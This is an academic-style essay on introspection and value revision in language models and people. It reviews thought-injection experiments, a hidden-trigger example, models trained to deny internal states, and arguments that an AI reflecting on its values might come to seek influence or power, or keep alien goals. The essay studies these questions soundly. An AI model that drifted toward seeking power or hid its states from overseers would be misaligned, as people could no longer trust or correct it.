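Researchers also disagree about what counts as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comşa and Shanahan suggest a lightweight definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply with an example in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him and shows him the thermometer. If he then says he has a fever, his temperature caused an accurate report, but he has not introspected. Song and colleagues propose that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with equal or less computation.

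In one experiment, four models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, had been high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. A model judging its own sentence was no more accurate than another model judging it, and neither did better than chance.

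In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) raise a different problem, that whatever changes a state inside a model might also directly cause the model's report of that state. This generalizes the doubt Plunkett and colleagues had about their own shoppers. A model trained to take risks might have a stored belief, "I am risk-seeking", that has no connection to the preference itself. If the preference alone disappeared, the model would still say it was risk-seeking. Morris and Plunkett care about this because no training can store a correct belief for every situation, so such reports may fail in unfamiliar ones.

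The two problems are easy to confuse. The man's report depends on his temperature, since the thermometer would have shown a different number if his temperature had been different, but he has no advantage over anyone else who can read it. Perhaps only the model can report the stored belief, but that belief doesn't depend on the preference at all.

### Injected thoughts

Morris and Plunkett know of only one experiment that seems to rule out bypassing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model noticed "thoughts" that he put into its activations. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", he recorded the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He told the model that he could inject thoughts and would do so in half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one. While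 it answered, he steered it with the vector at one layer, at various strengths. To succeed, the model had to say that it detected a thought before it mentioned the word, and then identify the word correctly.

The best models in the study, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. The standard models never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through Opus 4.1, and abstract words such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked best. A weak injection often went unnoticed, while a strong one took over the model's answer. In one failed trial with the word "ocean", the model added "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed" after denying that it had detected anything.

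The vector for "bread" contains nothing about injections, so it is hard to see how it could directly make a model say that it had received one. Naming the word is much weaker evidence, because a model injected with that vector may say "bread" whenever it has to say something. Morris and Plunkett have since added a note that even the report of an injection may have the same problem.

Lindsey also used injections to change what a model took to be its own intention. He placed an unrelated word such as "bread" in the model's answer, as though the model had written it. When he asked about the word, the model usually called it an accident. If he also injected "bread" into the activations preceding the word, the model tended to accept it as intended. So the model seems to use its earlier activations to judge whether it intended a word. This is inner access, but it led the model to accept an intention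 Lindsey had planted.

### Noticing something without knowing what

An injection might also disturb the model in a way that makes its usual answer less likely. Since the model usually answers "no" when asked about injected thoughts, this would make "yes" more likely. Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

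*Introspection or entropy?* argues that counting answers can hide a general push toward "yes". Let *d* be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". If these are the only two answers, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). Suppose the injection adds 3 to *d* for every question. If *d* was −2 for the question about thoughts, the probability of "yes" rises from 12% to 73%. If *d* was −10 for "Is the Earth flat?", it rises from 0.005% to 0.09%, which is too small a change to notice by counting answers.

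*Introspection or entropy?* reports *d* for 14 open models. On average, injections shifted answers to the question about thoughts no more than answers to the factual questions, although some models showed large differences in one direction or the other. Injections also tended to shift answers to questions with an obvious "yes" answer towards "no", as expected if they make the model less certain. In another test, the experimenter injected one word and asked about a thought of either that word or an unrelated one. No model was significantly more likely to say "yes" when asked about the injected word.

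Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, agree that models are poor at identifying what was injected, but think they do detect that something was. They tested two very large open models with 821 words and found detection rates of up to 54% in Qwen and 32% in Llama, depending on the layer, with no false alarms. To avoid the trouble with counting answers, they also measured the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" inside the models. Injections raised this ratio for the question about thoughts, often at least tenfold, but lowered it for ordinary questions with the answer "no".

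Their other controls are less reassuring. At some layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where it did better, it said in 29% of coherent answers under injection that it could feel its hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below its rate of detecting real injections at that layer, so a tendency to say "yes" doesn't seem to explain all of the detections, but the remainder is smaller than the headline figures.

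When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong word, the word was "apple" 75% of the time. Its wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If it had been partly aware of the content, we would expect them to be related to the injected word. Lederman and Mahowald also put the injected word into the model's earlier reply, where the model could read it. This improved its naming of the word more than its detection of the injection. They compare the result to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may notice that something has affected them and then invent a plausible story about what it was.

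### Signals that do not reach the answer

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that information in a model's activations can be missing from its answer. They injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed an earlier part of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking about it. The model answered "yes" 0.3% of the time after an injection and 0.2% without one. But when they converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities, "yes" became very likely near the end of the network and then faded in the last few layers.

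A text explaining how the model might detect earlier injections raised its "yes" rate to 39.9% after an injection but to only 0.8% without one. The model could also often pick the concept from a list of nine, which is better than Lederman and Mahowald's work suggests. With the most favourable prompt, it identified "programming" almost every time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". These results depended heavily on the prompt and the model. In a larger Llama model, the same explanatory text made detection worse.

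In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues trace how Gemma-3-27B detects an injected concept. Features in the later layers, which they call gate features, push the model towards its usual answer of "no". Hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers respond to different kinds of unusual activity, each contributing a little evidence, and together they can suppress the gate features. When the researchers injected a concept but reset the main gate features to their normal activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model still often named the concept when made to begin its answer with "yes", because naming relies largely on other parts of the network.

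The gates appear to come from a particular kind of training. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, Gemma reported detecting thoughts about 40% of the time, whether or not there were any. In OLMo, another model with published copies from each stage of training, the ability did not appear after training on good answers alone, but only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

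Models may also learn during training to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Adding one trained vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts without any false alarms. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that it has no information about the state.

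They also found that some vectors triggered detection when added in either direction. This counts against the idea that certain vectors point towards "yes", since the opposite vector would then point towards "no". It doesn't rule out the explanation in *Introspection or entropy?* that any disturbance makes a confident "no" less confident.

Smaller models may have the information but be unable to report it. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, changed the activations of eight models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked the models whether anything had changed. Given one altered run and one normal run, their answers distinguished the two 50.07% of the time, which is chance. Linear probes, tested on two of the models, did detect the changes from the activations, with 95.8% and 75% accuracy. A model fine-tuned to report such changes made no mistakes in 200 trials. One Qwen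 model always gave the same answer, but was noticeably less confident in it when its activations had been changed.

### Whether revision needs inner access

Even a model that detected every injected thought might not detect its own values this way. The detectors in Gemma respond to departures from the model's normal activations, such as an injection. A value that the model has always had is part of what is normal for it, as B's liking for quiet machines is for B, so there is no reason to expect the detectors to respond to it.

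Whether a self-report comes from the value or from inference may not matter for revision. A man who wants to know whether he has a fever doesn't need privileged access to his temperature, because a thermometer works better. B learned from its own purchases that it pays $300 per point of noise, and it can use that figure to decide what to change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* would not call this introspection, because the paper requires the state to influence the report internally, not through the model's earlier outputs. But the figure would have been different if B had cared less about noise, and that dependence seems to be what an agent needs to describe a value or check a change.

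The stricter definition from *Privileged Self-Access Matters* is more important to a developer deciding whether to question a model or test it than to the agent itself. If an outsider could learn everything the model knows about itself just as easily, the developer may as well test it. The agent has reason to care about whether its belief about itself is stored, not whether others could learn the same thing, because a stored belief would stay the same after a successful revision and make the revision look like a failure.

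There are two cases in which inference might still be too little for the agent.

### A value that has just changed

Inference can start from what the agent already believes about itself or from new observations. After a value changes, the old beliefs are out of date. The experiments with new attitudes suggest that people's predictions then follow the attitude they avow.

Someone who has just tried to revise a value is much like those participants. He has decided to care less about status, so his explicit attitude has changed, but his implicit one may not have. If he asks himself whether the revision worked, he will probably infer that it did. B has a similar problem if it retrains itself on made-up pairs. The training may teach it to say that it counts noise double, in the way Morris and Plunkett describe, whether or not it now pays $600 a point.

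New observations avoid this, because B can repeat its tests on pairs of machines without consulting any belief about what it values. This is harder for people, who know what they are testing and what they hope to find. The man could watch how he feels when a rival wins a prize, but he may have to wait a year for that to happen, and he will be trying to react well when it does. A test such as an IAT helps because he can't easily give the answers he would like to give.

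Inner access would make checking quicker if it were accurate enough. Binder's altered GPT-4o had no record of its new behaviour but still leaned towards the right predictions, which an agent relying on old beliefs could not have done. However, most of its predictions about the changed cases were wrong. An agent could use such impressions to decide what to test first, but it would be unwise to rely on them without testing.

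### A value that rarely shows

Observation can also miss a value that rarely affects B's choices. Suppose a value, such as a willingness to buy a dangerous machine when it is very cheap, affects one choice in a thousand. If B tests itself on 500 random choices, the chance that it never sees the value's effect is 0.999^500, or about 61%. B would need about 3,000 choices for a 95% chance of seeing the effect at least once, and it could not tell from one odd purchase what had caused it.

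B can do much better if it guesses where to look and tests itself only on dangerous machines. The guess has to come from a theory about what might influence B, and Nisbett and Wilson's argument counts against inference at this step. The shoppers could have discovered their preference in a minute by rearranging the stockings, but they had no reason to try because it didn't occur to them that position could affect their choice. Similarly, a model with a hidden trigger can test any trigger it thinks of, but it may never think of the right one.

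Inner access would probably not do better. While B compares two safe machines, its attitude to danger may not affect its activations and may exist only in weights that this comparison doesn't use. In that case, B would have nothing to notice until it met or imagined a dangerous machine.

Imagining one's choice is close to the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues propose, and it has the same limits. Their models could often predict a letter or a choice between two options, but not a story. Similarly, a person can predict whether he would refuse a bribe in a single meeting more reliably than how he would act after two years of debt and friendly lunches. For values that appear only in such circumstances, an agent may have to rely on records of others like itself, or wait until it faces those circumstances.

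Inner access may be most useful as an alarm. If B's processing is unusual when it meets a dangerous machine, B might notice this without knowing the cause, as Qwen did. It should then vary the price, the noise and the danger one at a time to find the cause, and not trust its first explanation, which could be a wrong guess like "apple".

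## Judging a value by standards that are themselves implicit

Suppose B has tested itself on enough machines to be sure that it avoids noise rather than weight, and has written down that it pays $300 a point. It now has to decide whether $300 is too much. Agent A would judge this by its formula, and every number in the formula would pass that test. B may have other values to judge by, such as saving money or caring about the family downstairs. But if B learned these from examples too, it will be judging one implicit value by others that it may be no better at describing.

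### Wanting to want something else

Philosophers usually start from a 1971 essay by Harry Frankfurt, reprinted in *Free Will* (Watson 1982). Frankfurt compares two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and fights it but always fails. The other has never considered whether he would like to want something else. Both may have some wish to abstain, but only the unwilling addict has a second-order volition, a desire about which of his desires should move him to act. He wants the wish to abstain to move him, so he can say that the craving moves him against his will. Frankfurt calls the other addict a wanton. A wanton may plan cleverly how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act.

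Wanting to have a desire is not always a second-order volition. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel the craving to understand his patients better, while making sure he could never act on it. A man who wants to care less about status does have a second-order volition, because he wants his choices to change.

In a footnote, Frankfurt mentions someone who admires another person so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves her, without knowing what that is. Frankfurt raises the case only as a possible exception to his claim that nobody can want to be moved by a desire he doesn't already have. But it resembles B training itself on its neighbour's purchases, and it suggests that an agent can want a new value without being able to state it.

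Watson objects that a second-order desire is just one more desire. If the addict's craving doesn't represent his own standpoint, it is unclear why his wish to be rid of it should. A man could even be a wanton about his second-order desires, having them without caring whether they prevail over his other desires. The origin of these desires may also give them no special authority. The citizens of *Brave New World* presumably want to have the desires they have, because their rulers conditioned them to. Watson admits that this last problem also affects his own theory.

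The objection also applies to dispositions. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, follows the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami in denying that dispositions of any order amount to a commitment. Someone may be disposed to become a compulsive social media user without thinking he ought to be one. A person with a commitment is prepared to criticize himself when he falls short of it and to try to do better. Suppose a developer trained B to retrain itself whenever it paid more than $200 a point. B would then be disposed to change its dispositions, but it would not have judged that $300 was too much.

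Watson instead distinguishes valuing something from desiring it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby without thinking there is anything to be said for doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the aims and principles that he would say, in a cool and honest moment, make up a good life. This comes close to counting only explicit values as values. A woman brought up to think divorce wicked may recoil from leaving her husband although she sees no reason to stay. Watson would say that she doesn't value staying married.

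The cool moment is needed because, as Watson notes, some desires colour a person's judgement while they last, so that he calls a thing good only while he wants it. He can correct for this by waiting until the desire has passed. Waiting doesn't correct for an implicit value, however, because it is a lasting disposition. If a man's concern for status affects what he calls a good life, it will do so even when he is calm.

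The philosopher Richard Moran distinguishes discovering an attitude from making up one's mind. A woman who wonders whether she resents her brother can review how she has treated him, as an observer would. Or she can consider whether he has done anything to resent. If she concludes that he hasn't, that normally settles whether she resents him. If the resentment continues anyway, she can know about it only as she might know about someone else's, which Moran regards as a kind of estrangement from oneself.

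This estrangement seems to be common with implicit values. B discovered that it pays $300 a point for quiet. If it now considers what quiet is worth and concludes $600, it will still pay $300 until something changes its weights. To revise a value deliberately, an agent needs to know both how much it values something now and how much it thinks that thing is worth, and it can easily mistake one answer for the other. Participants in the experiments on new attitudes did something like this when they predicted that their implicit attitudes would match their stated ones.

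### When the implicit value is the better one

The standards by which an agent judges a value can be worse than the value itself. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) gives a famous example from Mark Twain's novel. Huck is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience begins to torment him, because he believes he is robbing Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, and Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. When two slave-hunters ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white, he tries to tell the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white. He is sure that he has done wrong out of weakness.

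Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in. He can argue for it at length, and all he has against it is that he feels sick. If Huck had tried to revise his values deliberately, he could have noticed that he goes soft when Jim thanks him, described this correctly, judged it by the principles he sincerely held, and trained himself out of it. Even if he had done each step well, the revision would have made him a worse person.

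The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Bennett makes Huck's sympathy sound too much like a blind feeling. In her view, Huck can't betray Jim because he has come to see him as a person during their weeks together, although he could never put it that way. She thinks Huck deserves credit for responding to a good reason, even though he doesn't recognize it as one. Bennett's account implies that Huck was lucky to have kind feelings. But if Arpaly is right, an implicit value can contain something the agent has understood but can't yet say, and an agent that weighs only the reasons it can state when revising its values will discard that understanding.

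Bennett uses Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, as an example of someone whose principles overrode his feelings. Himmler spoke of the murder of the Jews as a heavy duty, and praised his men for carrying it out without losing their human feelings. He seems to have kept some of his own, since he suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions that his doctor attributed to the conflict between his feelings and his principles. He saw these feelings as something to endure. The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards had no such conflict. He taught that the saints in heaven would not pity the damned, because they would know that pity was not fitting, and Bennett suspects that ordinary sympathy played little part in his life. An agent that wanted its feelings to match its principles would consider Edwards a success.

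Implicit values are not always better than explicit ones. Bennett also describes a mother whose sick child clings to her and screams at the sight of the doctor. Out of sympathy, she wants to hold the child and send the doctor away, but she would do better to act on her judgment that the child needs treatment. The manager who is slow to link women with leadership would likewise do better to trust his stated values. An agent therefore can't use a general rule to decide which kind of value to trust.

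Huck doesn't revise anything in the end. He concludes that doing right is too much trouble and decides to do "whichever come handiest at the time". Bennett thinks Huck missed a better option, changing his principles to fit his sympathies. The poet Wilfred Owen did this in the First World War. He had been an enthusiastic soldier, but after watching a man choke to death in a gas attack, he could no longer believe that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. Bennett doesn't think sympathy should always override principles, because principles can guide a person through periods of anger or depression, when they feel little for anyone.

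### The regress

If B judges its concern for quiet by its concern for the family downstairs, someone could ask whether the second concern is any good. To answer, B would need a further standard, and then another to judge that one. Frankfurt noticed that desires about desires could continue in this way without end, but he thought a person could stop without being arbitrary by committing himself decisively. A man who wholeheartedly wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work has no further question to ask about that desire. But this shows only that he has no objection to it, and Edwards seems to have been as wholehearted as anyone.

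Writing the standard down doesn't end the regress either. Suppose B adopts the rule "spend no more on comfort than on necessities". It must still decide whether quiet is a comfort or a necessity, using its learned sense of those words. As Smith argued about the chess player who consults an inner board, a system must at some point simply act. Agent A avoids the problem only because its formula needs no interpretation and it never checks whether the formula is right.

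If an agent could judge well only by a standard it had already checked, deliberate revision would be impossible. People don't require this of other kinds of judgement. A man who doubts what he sees in dim light walks over and touches it, though he has never proved that his sense of touch is reliable. The philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium applies similar reasoning to values. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes it as repeatedly revising one's principles and one's judgements about cases until they no longer conflict. Suppose a father believes that he should spend the same on each of his children, but also that he was right to pay for his daughter's operation. He might change the principle to require equal concern instead of equal spending, or he might decide that he owes his son something. The principle and the judgement can each correct the other,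 and neither has to be settled first.

On this view, an agent may question any of its values, but not all of them at once. Watson similarly says that a person can reject some of their aims only from the standpoint of others. Bennett holds that nobody can coherently call the whole of his own morality bad, just as nobody can coherently say "I believe this, but it is false." Yet Bennett is sure that his own morality contains mistakes, and he would be glad to have them corrected.

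This seems to be a good answer to the regress, but it works less well for implicit values than for stated ones. An implicit value can enter the process only through the judgements it produces. Huck's sympathy could have counted if he had treated his sick feeling as the judgement that it would be wrong to betray Jim. But he took the feeling for weakness, so he never weighed it. Some implicit values may produce no judgements. Masha's old dietary law survives in the question she asks before lunch, and it has its effect before she makes a judgement.

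Consistency also leaves open which preference to revise. The traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis can remove the circle by reversing any one of these preferences. Reversing the first puts New York on top, reversing the second puts Chicago on top, and reversing the third puts Memphis on top. Another implicit preference probably decides which one she reverses. Huck, too, could have become consistent by giving up either his acceptance of slavery or his loyalty to Jim. Philosophers have begun to simulate when different people's equilibria converge. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* links reflective equilibrium in language models to greater accuracy and truthfulness, which is encouraging for questions that have a true answer. Philosophers disagree about whether "how much is quiet worth?" has one.

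A further problem for a neural network is that revising one value may change its others. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, point out that developers who adjust one value in a language model can unintentionally shift others. B might retrain itself for the sake of the family downstairs and end up caring less about them.

Some writers see reflective equilibrium in how companies already train language models. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares the text a model first learns from to a person's unexamined intuitions, and the later rounds of feedback, criticism and revision to the search for coherence. Testers then try to provoke bad behaviour to check whether the result is stable. The comparison reasonably describes the whole process, but developers do much of the judging, so it doesn't show that the model judges its own values.

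### Recasting old values as cases of a simpler one

An agent that wants its values to cohere may also look for one value that explains the others. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this value systematization, which he defines in *Value systematization* as learning to represent one's previous values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. For example, a person who is bothered by litter, dead rivers and felled forests may come to think of herself as an environmentalist. Ngo compares this to physics, where Newton's mechanics became a special case of relativity. An agent revising its values has to balance simplicity against keeping its existing values, which Ngo calls conservatism, much as a physicist has to balance simplicity against fitting the data.

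His clearest example is utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most welfare. Utilitarians start from much the same intuitions as other people and end with a single value that covers most of those intuitions. They also have to accept some conclusions they would once have found repugnant.

Suppose a woman tells the truth, keeps her promises, looks after her parents and gives to charity. She notices that all of these usually make people happier, and considers replacing them with the single value of making people happy. She goes through 20 past decisions that she still thinks were right. The new value agrees with 18 of them. One of the others was to burn a dead friend's letters unread, as she had promised him, although a biographer would have been delighted to have them. Ngo gives no formula, but a simple one shows the trade-off:

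cost = number of values + *c* × number of old judgements reversed

Here *c* measures how conservative she is. Keeping her four values carries a penalty of 4, and switching carries a penalty of 1 + 2*c*. If *c* is 1, the penalty for switching is 3, so she switches. If *c* is 2, it is 5, so she keeps her four values. The outcome therefore depends on *c*, a standard she has probably never stated.

If she does switch, she loses the idea that she can owe something to the dead. She may keep most of her promises, but only because people are happier when she does. She could also have lost this idea without noticing, because an agent can protect only the values that show up in the cases it thinks of. If her friend were still alive and the other case hadn't come to mind, the new value would have agreed with every decision she reviewed, and switching would have cost 1 however conservative she was.

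After an agent's values change, it may not see what it lost as a loss. Ngo mentions a psychological theory that morality has five foundations, one of which is avoiding harm. Many people in the West have come to treat harm as basic and the other four as means of preventing it. They are much less likely than others to condemn a harmless offence, such as eating a dead person who had agreed to it. Some would call this progress and others would say that these people have forgotten what the other foundations were for, but each side is judging by the values it now has.

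In a reply to the forum post *People Can Start Investigating AI Value Reflection and Systematization*, a commenter suggests that summarizing your feelings could change them. In his example, someone notices that he feels bad when people and some animals suffer, and sums this up as "I don't like it when other beings feel bad". After repeating this often enough, he may start to feel bad about shrimp, which never troubled him before. The commenter calls the example cartoonish and knows of no experiment that tests the idea. If the idea is right, describing a value can change it without the agent deciding to, though the change might still be for the better, as it would be for the shrimp in this example.

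Ngo worries that an AI system that values emotional connection with people and appearing trustworthy might reinterpret both as instances of gaining influence over them. A system that values obedience and human morality might instead come to value doing what people would have wanted on reflection. He expects such changes to be hard to predict or detect. They could result from training alone, or from a model reasoning about which new value would best fit its old ones. He also points out that people rarely feel any need to systematize their taste in food, so an agent may leave many of its values as they are.

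### Taking over a ready-made measure

A simpler value can also come from outside. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple on holiday in Europe who wore step counters. They refused to go to the opera with a friend because it didn't involve enough steps, and cancelled dinners when they were behind on their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but the step count was clear in a way that the other considerations were not.

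Nguyen's definition of value capture has three conditions. The agent has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Its surroundings offer a stated version of some value, usually simplified and often a number. The agent adopts this version unchanged, and it comes to dominate the agent's reasoning in that area. Nguyen's main case is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine *US News and World Report*. According to the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, applicants once had to work out what they wanted from a legal education, because different schools had different missions. After the rankings appeared, most tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could.

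A person can use a measure without letting it replace the value it is meant to serve. A man who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy may count his steps for three months, then ask himself whether he feels any better, and stop if he doesn't. He is still judging the step count by his richer value. But he can do this only if he can consult that value, and if it is implicit, the step count may be the only thing he can consult with any confidence.

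B could run into this as soon as it has described its value. Suppose the purchases it learned from gave it a dislike of certain noises, above all a high whine during the spin. It tests itself, finds that the decibel figure on the label predicts its choices fairly well, and writes down "$300 a decibel". It then retrains itself to match that description. It may end up buying a machine with a low decibel figure and a terrible whine, and it would not notice the mistake because it would check the result with the same figure.

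Nguyen also describes application capture, which leaves the stated value untouched. An academic may say throughout her career that she cares about truth and understanding, but judge each article's success by how often it is cited and write the next one accordingly. If she reviewed the values she avows, she would find nothing to revise. She would have to look at how she applies them, which is where the regress suggested an agent's implicit standards would be.

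### Where an AI's reflection would lead

If an agent judges its values by its other values, the outcome should depend on the values it starts with. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares conclude that an AI with strange preferences will probably still have strange ones after it has reflected. They argue that evolution shaped people to spread their genes, but people who reflect on their lives don't decide to spend them at sperm and egg donation clinics, because they would rather love a few children and they judge their options by that preference.

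Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall will want to correct its bad predictions, because almost any goal is easier to reach with good ones. But they expect it to endorse the goal itself, much as Omohundro's chess robot would go on valuing chess. They also think reflection could remove whatever human values an AI began with. For example, an AI that has an impulse of curiosity but isn't fond of being curious may replace the impulse with a calculation of what each piece of information is worth.

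An AI could fully understand what its makers wanted without wanting it too. This is the weak point in the argument that reflection will bring AI closer to human values. People who expect this reason that a capable AI will notice conflicts among its goals, as humans do, and will understand what its makers intended. They conclude that it should then repair its faults, including faulty goals.

The cheesecake argument is convincing for an agent as tidy as A. Its implications are less clear for an agent whose values and standards for judging them are both implicit. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people don't change in a tidy way. Someone who drives to the same shop a hundred times may grow fond of the drive, and people who cared nothing about the enslavement of strangers have come to care. They also know several people who trace their outlook to a single thought at about the age of six, and who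 doubt they would have had that thought on another day. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that AI systems will be unpredictable in their own ways.

That seems right, but unpredictability is not evidence that an AI will end up far from human values. Where it ends up depends largely on whether it has learned human ways of judging as well as particular human values. Language models learn from a lot of writing in which people argue about what to care about, which is some reason to expect them to judge values as people do. But a model could also learn to produce such arguments without their affecting what it values. Ngo expects early AI systems to be at least as conservative as people, and so reluctant to adopt a goal that looked alien to them. But he thinks systematizing their values might lead them to want power.

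There is little evidence so far. In the forum post *Evaluating stability of unreflective alignment*, "unreflective" describes methods of giving an AI good values that are not meant to survive the AI's own reflection on them. In the paper of the same name, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) looked for early signs of trouble in GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They worry that a model will step back from what it is doing, consider what would happen if its priorities were different, and then change them. Unstable preferences would make this more likely.

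GPT-4's preferences were circular less often than GPT-3.5-turbo's, and it always removed a circle when given the choice. Lucassen and colleagues nevertheless associate greater capability with less stable preferences. This is puzzling if stability means having few circles, but makes more sense if it means being unwilling to change. The test used two models that are now old, and we can't tell from a model's readiness to be consistent which preferences it would keep, as the example of the traveller's three cities shows.

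Mazeika and colleagues found hardly any circular preferences in the largest models they tested, but later work complicates that result. *Incoherent Values?* uses a harder test, in which one option is a slightly improved version of another. A model might prefer job A to job B, and job B to job A with slightly higher pay, even though it prefers job A with the higher pay to job A without it. The preprint concludes that models are still some way from having coherent values. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* reports that, for most models, a ranking of the model's values matched the trade-offs it made in a small set of longer tests. But rewording a request that a model was inclined to refuse, so that it appealed to the model's highly ranked values, generally did not change whether the model refused. When six models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, they mostly settled on honesty,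 clarity and curiosity, although *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) warns that this measures only the values they state. None of these studies tracked whether a learned value changed as a model reflected.

### Whether thinking first helps

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested whether language models act on their stated values if they reason before replying. They used 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice. For each one, a model first labelled each of ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, as one its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral about. It then wrote a reply, either immediately or after reasoning in four steps. Another model judged which values the reply encouraged or discouraged.

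The researchers scored the match between statement and reply from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to the three possible labels so that a model couldn't do well by getting only the commonest one right. Random labels would score about 0.3. On a sample of 500 situations, the results were:

| Model | Reply at once | Reply after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
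| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning made the match worse in three of the four models and better in Gemini. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. Rakshit and colleagues also measured the distance between the values stated and those in the reply:

*D* = (1/2*K*) · Σ |*v*_*k* − *a*_*k*|

Here *K* is 10, and *v*_*k* and *a*_*k* are the stated and expressed positions on value *k*, scored as 1 for encouraging, 0 for neutral and −1 for discouraging. A value scored as encouraged in the stated position but left out of the reply adds 0.05 to the distance. Over all the situations, GPT-4o's average distance rose from 0.1685 to 0.1785 when it reasoned first, equivalent to a rise from about 3.4 such omissions per reply to about 3.6. Some omissions may be harmless, since good advice about a quarrel with a landlord need not touch on ten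 values.

GPT-4o tended to mention stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning but leave them out of its advice. It was more likely to keep security and concern for others. Rakshit and colleagues suspect that training models to give acceptable answers causes this. If so, a model can recognize a value and use it as a premise while a learned disposition still determines what it recommends.

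They also tried to close the gap. When a second system revised GPT-4o's reasoning to fit its stated values, the match barely improved, from 0.432 to 0.444 after two rounds. When the system rewrote the final reply, the match rose from 0.451 to 0.577. The same kind of automated judge guided and scored the rewriting, which favours the method. But when people judged which reply better matched the stated values, without knowing which had been rewritten, they chose the rewritten one in about two-thirds of cases where they had a preference.

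Checking an agent's answers against its stated values is a fair test of consistency, but it assumes the stated values are right. A system that revised its answers this way would have detected that Huck Finn's answer to the slave-hunters conflicted with his stated beliefs, and would have rewritten it.

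## What changes implicit attitudes in people

The manager who is slow to link women with leadership is better placed than Huck, because she judges her implicit attitude by a good standard. She wants to be rid of it, and how she should try depends on what kind of state it is. If it works like a belief, she could read the research on female executives and expect the slowness to fade. If it works like a reflex, the research won't help and she will have to train herself out of it.

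### Four accounts of the attitude

Psychologists long took for granted the associative account, on which the manager associates men with leadership because she has so often encountered the two together. An association isn't a claim about the world, so no argument can refute it. It should weaken only through reconditioning, for example if she repeatedly sees women paired with leadership. The psychologist Bertram Gawronski and colleagues found some support for this when they had people practise answering "no" to stereotypical pairings or "yes" to pairings that broke the stereotype. Saying "yes" weakened the stereotype on an implicit measure, but saying "no" if anything strengthened it, apparently because attending to a pairing mattered more than rejecting it.

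The philosopher Tamar Gendler thinks implicit attitudes include more than links between ideas. A visitor on a glass walkway above the Grand Canyon knows it will hold her but trembles and wants to get off. Gendler calls her state an alief, which combines how the situation looks, a feeling and an urge to act. The surroundings set off all three at once. In an experiment by Paul Rozin and colleagues, participants watched sugar being poured into two bottles, then labelled one "sugar" and the other "sodium cyanide" themselves. They were less willing to drink from the bottle labelled as poison. Evidence can't correct an alief like this, because the person already has the right belief. Gendler instead recommends rehearsing new habits and using imagination to redirect attention.

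The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that implicit attitudes are unconscious beliefs. If so, they should respond to argument and combine with other beliefs to produce new ones. He points to experiments in which people learned that someone they disliked also disliked a third person. Their implicit evaluations of the third person were favourable, as though they had reasoned that the enemy of an enemy is a friend. If implicit attitudes were only associations, these evaluations should have been unfavourable, because the third person was linked with both a disliked person and that person's dislike. In other experiments, strong arguments changed implicit attitudes more than weak ones did, at least when people had reason to think carefully about the arguments.

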